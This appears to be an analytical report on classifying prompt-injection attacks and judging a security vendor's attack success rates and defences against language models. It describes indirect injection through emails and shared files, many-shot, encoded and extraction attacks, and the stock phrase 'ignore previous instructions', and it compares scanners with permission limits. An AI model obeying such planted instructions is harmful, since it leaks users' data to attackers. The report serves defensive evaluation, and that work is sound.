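In OWASP's 2025 edition, the numbers would be LLM01, LLM06, LLM05 and LLM02. In NIST's terms, an attacker with resource control used indirect prompt injection to cause an integrity violation and then a privacy compromise. The privacy compromise fits best under "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) because the data came from a mailbox connected to the model.

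The three sets of labels are consistent with one another but would be useful to different people. A privacy officer needs to know that messages leaked. An engineer will get more from OWASP's four entries, since each suggests a different fix. NIST's capability label would help an investigator, because it points to the incoming email rather than to anything the user typed.

### Choosing a scheme

The white paper's impacts make a good first line in an incident report, but the report also needs NIST's capability and identifier to record how the attacker got in. An OWASP entry does not show this. LLM01, for instance, covers both a hostile user and a hostile web page. If nobody attacked the system, neither scheme applies, because Palo Alto Networks' covers only attacks and NIST's excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as ordinary inaccuracy. If an assistant invents a refund policy, the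 error therefore belongs under OWASP's misinformation entry or in an organisation's general error log.

OWASP's entries suit a risk register, the list of risks that an organisation tracks, better than Unit 42's categories do. Many of OWASP's entries name a weakness that a manager can assign to a team, while "goal hijacking" names an outcome that several teams might have to prevent. Auditors and customers are also more likely to recognise OWASP's terms. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 risks from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, so a register that uses those terms needs less translation for compliance work.

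The register's priorities should not follow OWASP's order, however. That order reflects a vote and incidents collected from many organisations, and the second entry may pose little risk to an internal tool with no access to private data. NIST doesn't settle the priorities either. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to accept because that depends on the application.

The white paper's techniques are most useful in test plans, because a tester has to try both a role-play and an encoded request, and neither OWASP's ten entries nor the identifiers in NIST's index distinguish the two. OWASP's list is still useful for deciding what to test. Respan, which sells such tests, suggests naming the application feature that exposes each weakness, such as document search for vector weaknesses, and reporting untested entries as untested rather than passed. The advice is sound because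 a tester who can only chat with an application cannot check its supply chain or training data.

A single entry in a test plan for a company's document assistant could use all three vocabularies. The tester plants an encoded instruction in a shared file to try to make the assistant reveal another employee's records. The encoding is obfuscation in Unit 42's terms, and the ability to alter the file is resource control in NIST's. If the assistant reveals the records, the tester logs goal hijacking and information leakage for Unit 42, LLM01:2026 and LLM02:2026 for OWASP, and an integrity violation followed by a privacy compromise for NIST.

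## How far to trust the report's success rates and defences

The white paper gives attack success rates, the share of test attacks that achieve their aim, for three of its four impacts. Palo Alto Networks tested eight language models with attack prompts from the public datasets CyberSecEval, Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt. The paper identifies each model only by a number and a size (the smallest has 7 billion parameters), so outsiders can't repeat the tests or tell which products the results describe.

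The company reports no tests of infrastructure attacks, although the CyberSecEval test suite covers one kind. It includes 500 prompts that ask a model to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code a model writes. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) found in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* that models complied with 35% of these prompts on average.

### Where the headline figures come from

Across the eight models, the average success rate was 30% on CyberSecEval, 48% on Tensor Trust and 32% on HackAPrompt. The white paper's introduction highlights higher figures.

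| Impact | Headline | Source of the headline | Other averages for the same impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail bypass | Up to 86%, average 50% | Many-shot attacks in CyberSecEval | Encoded text 11%, payload splitting 12% |
| Information leakage | Up to 88%, average 62% | Extraction attacks in Tensor Trust | HackAPrompt level 2, 57% |
| Goal hijacking | Average 50% | Output-formatting manipulation in CyberSecEval | "Ignore previous instructions" 38%, Tensor Trust hijacking 38%, HackAPrompt hijacking levels 1% to 45% |

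Of the three averages, the one for information leakage is the most representative, because a second dataset gives a similar result. The other two come from the highest of CyberSecEval's 15 rows.

The 50% figure for goal hijacking also fits its label poorly. Palo Alto Networks doesn't say where the figure comes from, but output-formatting manipulation is the only row labelled as hijacking that averages 50%. Bhatt and colleagues define this attack as asking for restricted content in another form, such as a translation. In their sample test, the attacker asks for a user's personal details, so a successful attack is an information leak. The "ignore previous instructions" row, which averages 38%, fits the white paper's definition of goal hijacking much better.

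The maximum success rates don't show how much the models differed. The extraction attacks that succeeded 88% of the time against one model succeeded 15% of the time against another, listed as "8X220B", which had the lowest overall success rate on all three datasets, between 14% and 17%. An average across eight unnamed models would be of little use to a company choosing one.

### How many prompts the 86% represents

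Palo Alto Networks does not give the number of many-shot prompts it used, but the success rates suggest there were seven. The rates for the eight models are 86%, 57%, 14%, 43%, 86%, 29%, 43% and 43%, and each is a whole number of sevenths, rounded to the nearest percent. If there were seven prompts, 86% means that six of them worked.

Twelve successes out of 14 would also give 86%, so the many-shot row alone doesn't establish how many prompts were tested. But the smallest prompt counts that fit each of the 15 rows add up to 251. Bhatt and colleagues describe 15 techniques but give no total for the prompt-injection tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the follow-up that the white paper cites, reports 251 test cases.

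The inferred counts also match, to two decimal places, the overall rates that Palo Alto Networks printed for seven of the eight models. For Model 1, they add up to 118 successes out of 251, which gives the printed 47.01%. The remaining model's 16.00% would fit 40 successes out of 250. Four of the table's 120 entries are a percentage point off, probably because of rounding. All these counts are inferred from the published table, but such a close match means they are very likely right.

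A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a small sample. For a success rate *p* in *n* tests, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 6/7 and *n* = 7, the formula gives a range of about 49% to 97%. The real uncertainty is greater because the formula assumes a random sample of attacks, but Meta's researchers wrote the prompts by hand. Palo Alto Networks also picked the highest of 120 entries for its headline, and the highest result from many small samples is likely to be partly due to luck.

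The 88% success rate for information leakage comes from a much larger sample. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) provides an extraction benchmark of 569 attacks and a hijacking benchmark of 775. Palo Alto Networks doesn't state that it used all of them, but seven of its eight combined rates match those proportions within rounding. If it used the full set, 88% is about 500 successes, with an interval of roughly 85% to 90%. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for this figure, and the choice of attacks matters more.

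### What the datasets measure

Tensor Trust is an online game in which players write instructions for a model that guards a secret access code. Other players try to extract the code, or to make the model grant access without it. For the benchmarks, Toyer and colleagues kept only attacks that had beaten the chosen defence on at least two of three models from 2023. The 88% is the rate at which these attacks also worked on another model. It reasonably measures how well attacks transfer, but it overstates the chance that a typical attempt will succeed.

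Toyer and colleagues also measured whether each model still granted access when someone entered the correct code, whereas the white paper reports only the attacks. Without that check, a model too weak to follow the rules of the game can look secure.

HackAPrompt has a similar selection problem. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes this competition, in which people wrote more than 600,000 prompts against three models that are now old. In the practice area, 7.7% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those submitted for scoring. Palo Alto Networks doesn't state which prompts it used, and the choice could greatly change the result.

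The white paper also wrongly describes level 2 as making the model print a set phrase. The task was to extract a hidden key, so "information leakage" is the right label. The hijacking levels did ask for a set phrase, and Schulhoff and colleagues replaced the term "goal hijacking" with "target phrase generation" for these attacks. Tensor Trust's hijacking attacks also aim at a fixed phrase, "access granted". Both datasets therefore measure goal hijacking in Perez and Ribeiro's narrow sense.

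CyberSecEval includes some failures that do little harm, such as a chatbot discussing a topic its developer ruled out. Bhatt and colleagues left out attacks that develop over several turns and attacks that software optimises against a model, which are among the strongest.

The overall CyberSecEval average is still believable, because Bhatt and colleagues reported success rates of 26% to 41% in 2024 and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports 20% to 40% for newer models. Like Palo Alto Networks, Bhatt and colleagues found that output-formatting manipulation often worked and encoded text rarely did. The white paper is good evidence that models available by early 2025 often failed against simple, published attacks, but weak evidence for its exact ranking of techniques. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed against deployed products.

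### Success rates in 2026

The white paper's success rates are out of date, because its prompts are from 2023 and 2024 and developers have had time to train newer models against them. If those prompts rarely succeed against a model today, the model might resist attacks in general or only familiar ones.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after each failure. Google says in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it makes its test attacks as strong as possible because weak ones are a poor measure of a system's susceptibility. In one email scenario, according to SecurityWeek, an attack that repeatedly refined its own prompts succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against the newer Gemini 2.5.

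Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has some of the most detailed figures for current models. They come from a benchmark of indirect attacks that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked across different models. A successful attack causes serious harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment.

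Attack success rates still vary greatly between models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

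Anthropic published these results about its own product, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions had not targeted, because attackers tailor their prompts to the models they are attacking. Its own models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, but its standard classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Attacks succeeded about as often whichever model answered. The results aren't directly comparable with the white paper's because its datasets are mostly direct attacks and many of their tests involve no serious harm.

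These benchmark attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic warns that fixed datasets can give false reassurance. They are likely to understate what a determined attacker could do. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times. Anthropic says real attackers usually can't study the target so closely and risk detection with each attempt, so the adaptive tests may overstate what most attackers will manage.

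The number of attempts and the type of application can affect an attack's success rate as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. If so, they warrant the same caution as the white paper's 86%.

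Later coding results also look strong. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Computer use remains weaker, even for Fable 5.1. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 4.1% of computer-use tests, compared with 0.3% of coding tests.

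Results for OpenAI's models also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrived through tools or outside content. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to jailbreaks is different from resistance to instructions planted in a document, so buyers should ask about both.

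### The recommended defences

Palo Alto Networks and Unit 42 organise their advice by impact. Most of that advice is to scan text as it enters or leaves the model.

| Impact | Recommended defences | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Scan inputs for prompt attacks; control access to data sources | The developer can't control who writes a web page or sends an email |
| Guardrail bypass | Scan inputs; check outputs for harmful or off-topic content | Scanners miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests |
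| Information leakage | Scan inputs and outputs for sensitive data; look for URLs that could carry it out | A scanner may recognise a customer record without knowing who is entitled to see it |
| Infrastructure attack | Use ordinary application security; scan for malware and harmful URLs | A harmless-looking command can do damage if the application has too many permissions |

Palo Alto Networks sells products for all of these scanning tasks, and the report's chapter on defences gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any of them. Unit 42's condensed version of the report includes access control on data sources, which needs no scanner.

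Meta published such rates for Prompt Guard, a free scanner it released in 2024. On direct jailbreaks that were not in its training data, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. On indirect attacks, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports that it caught 71.4% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an application read 100,000 documents and 100 of them contained planted instructions, a scanner with those rates would catch about 71 and miss 29. It would also flag 999 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. Newer scanners may do better, but to judge any of them, a buyer needs both rates and an estimate of how common attacks are.

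Output checks have drawbacks too. Meta's Llama Guard, used on both inputs and outputs, roughly halved the rate at which two Llama 3 models helped with cyberattacks. It also wrongly refused 10% of borderline but legitimate requests. Checking only outputs reduced the false refusals to 2%.

Palo Alto Networks warns that a scanner can develop serious gaps if nobody updates it for a few months. The company has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells updates, but Tensor Trust supports it. Over nine weeks, its players moved from simple demands to an effective role-play, and then to a rare word that confused the model.

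The white paper's advice on protecting an agent's memory also covers too little of the input. The company recommends threat detection on what the user enters, but in the Copilot Personal flaw the harmful instructions came from a web page, so a scanner would have to inspect that as well.

### Scanning and limiting permissions

NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's 2026 list both assume, as David C does, that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. They advise developers to limit what a misled model can do. For example, a developer could let an email assistant read only the message the user selected, or require the user's approval before it sends anything.

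The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In Unit 42's investment-assistant test, an input scanner would have found nothing suspicious in the plain request for another customer's transaction, but a permission check in the tool would have stopped it. A hard limit on answer length also limits the resources a request for endless repetition can use, even if a scanner misses it.

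Meta's researchers released scanners of their own, but they similarly advised developers to make a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, their first priority. On their test prompts, Llama Guard reduced the rate of compliance with code-interpreter attacks to zero, but they still expected real attackers to get past it.

Google doesn't expect scanning to eliminate the problem either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Similarly, Opus 4.6's safeguards helped, but attackers given 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half the computer-use tests.

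Limiting permissions doesn't prevent every attack. A public chatbot needs no special permission to produce abusive text. A résumé screener has to read résumés from strangers, and its assessment can be wrong even if it can't reject anyone by itself. An assistant that searches a whole mailbox needs broad access to be useful, and that access makes it dangerous. Scanning can reduce the number of attacks in all these cases and alert a security team to attempts.

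The two approaches therefore work best together, and major developers already combine them. In Gemini, Google uses classifiers to detect planted instructions, removes suspicious URLs and asks users to confirm some actions. Anthropic's coding agent has one check on incoming data and another that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. This is an advantage, but two checks can share a weakness, so multiplying their failure rates may underestimate the chance that an attack gets past both.

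Permissions should come first in the design because they determine how much damage a missed attack can do. A developer can test them by turning off the scanner in a copy of the application that contains no real data, then planting a harmless instruction in a document, such as one to send out a dummy customer record. If the model can send the record without anyone's approval, the application needs tighter permissions, however high the scanner's detection rate is.
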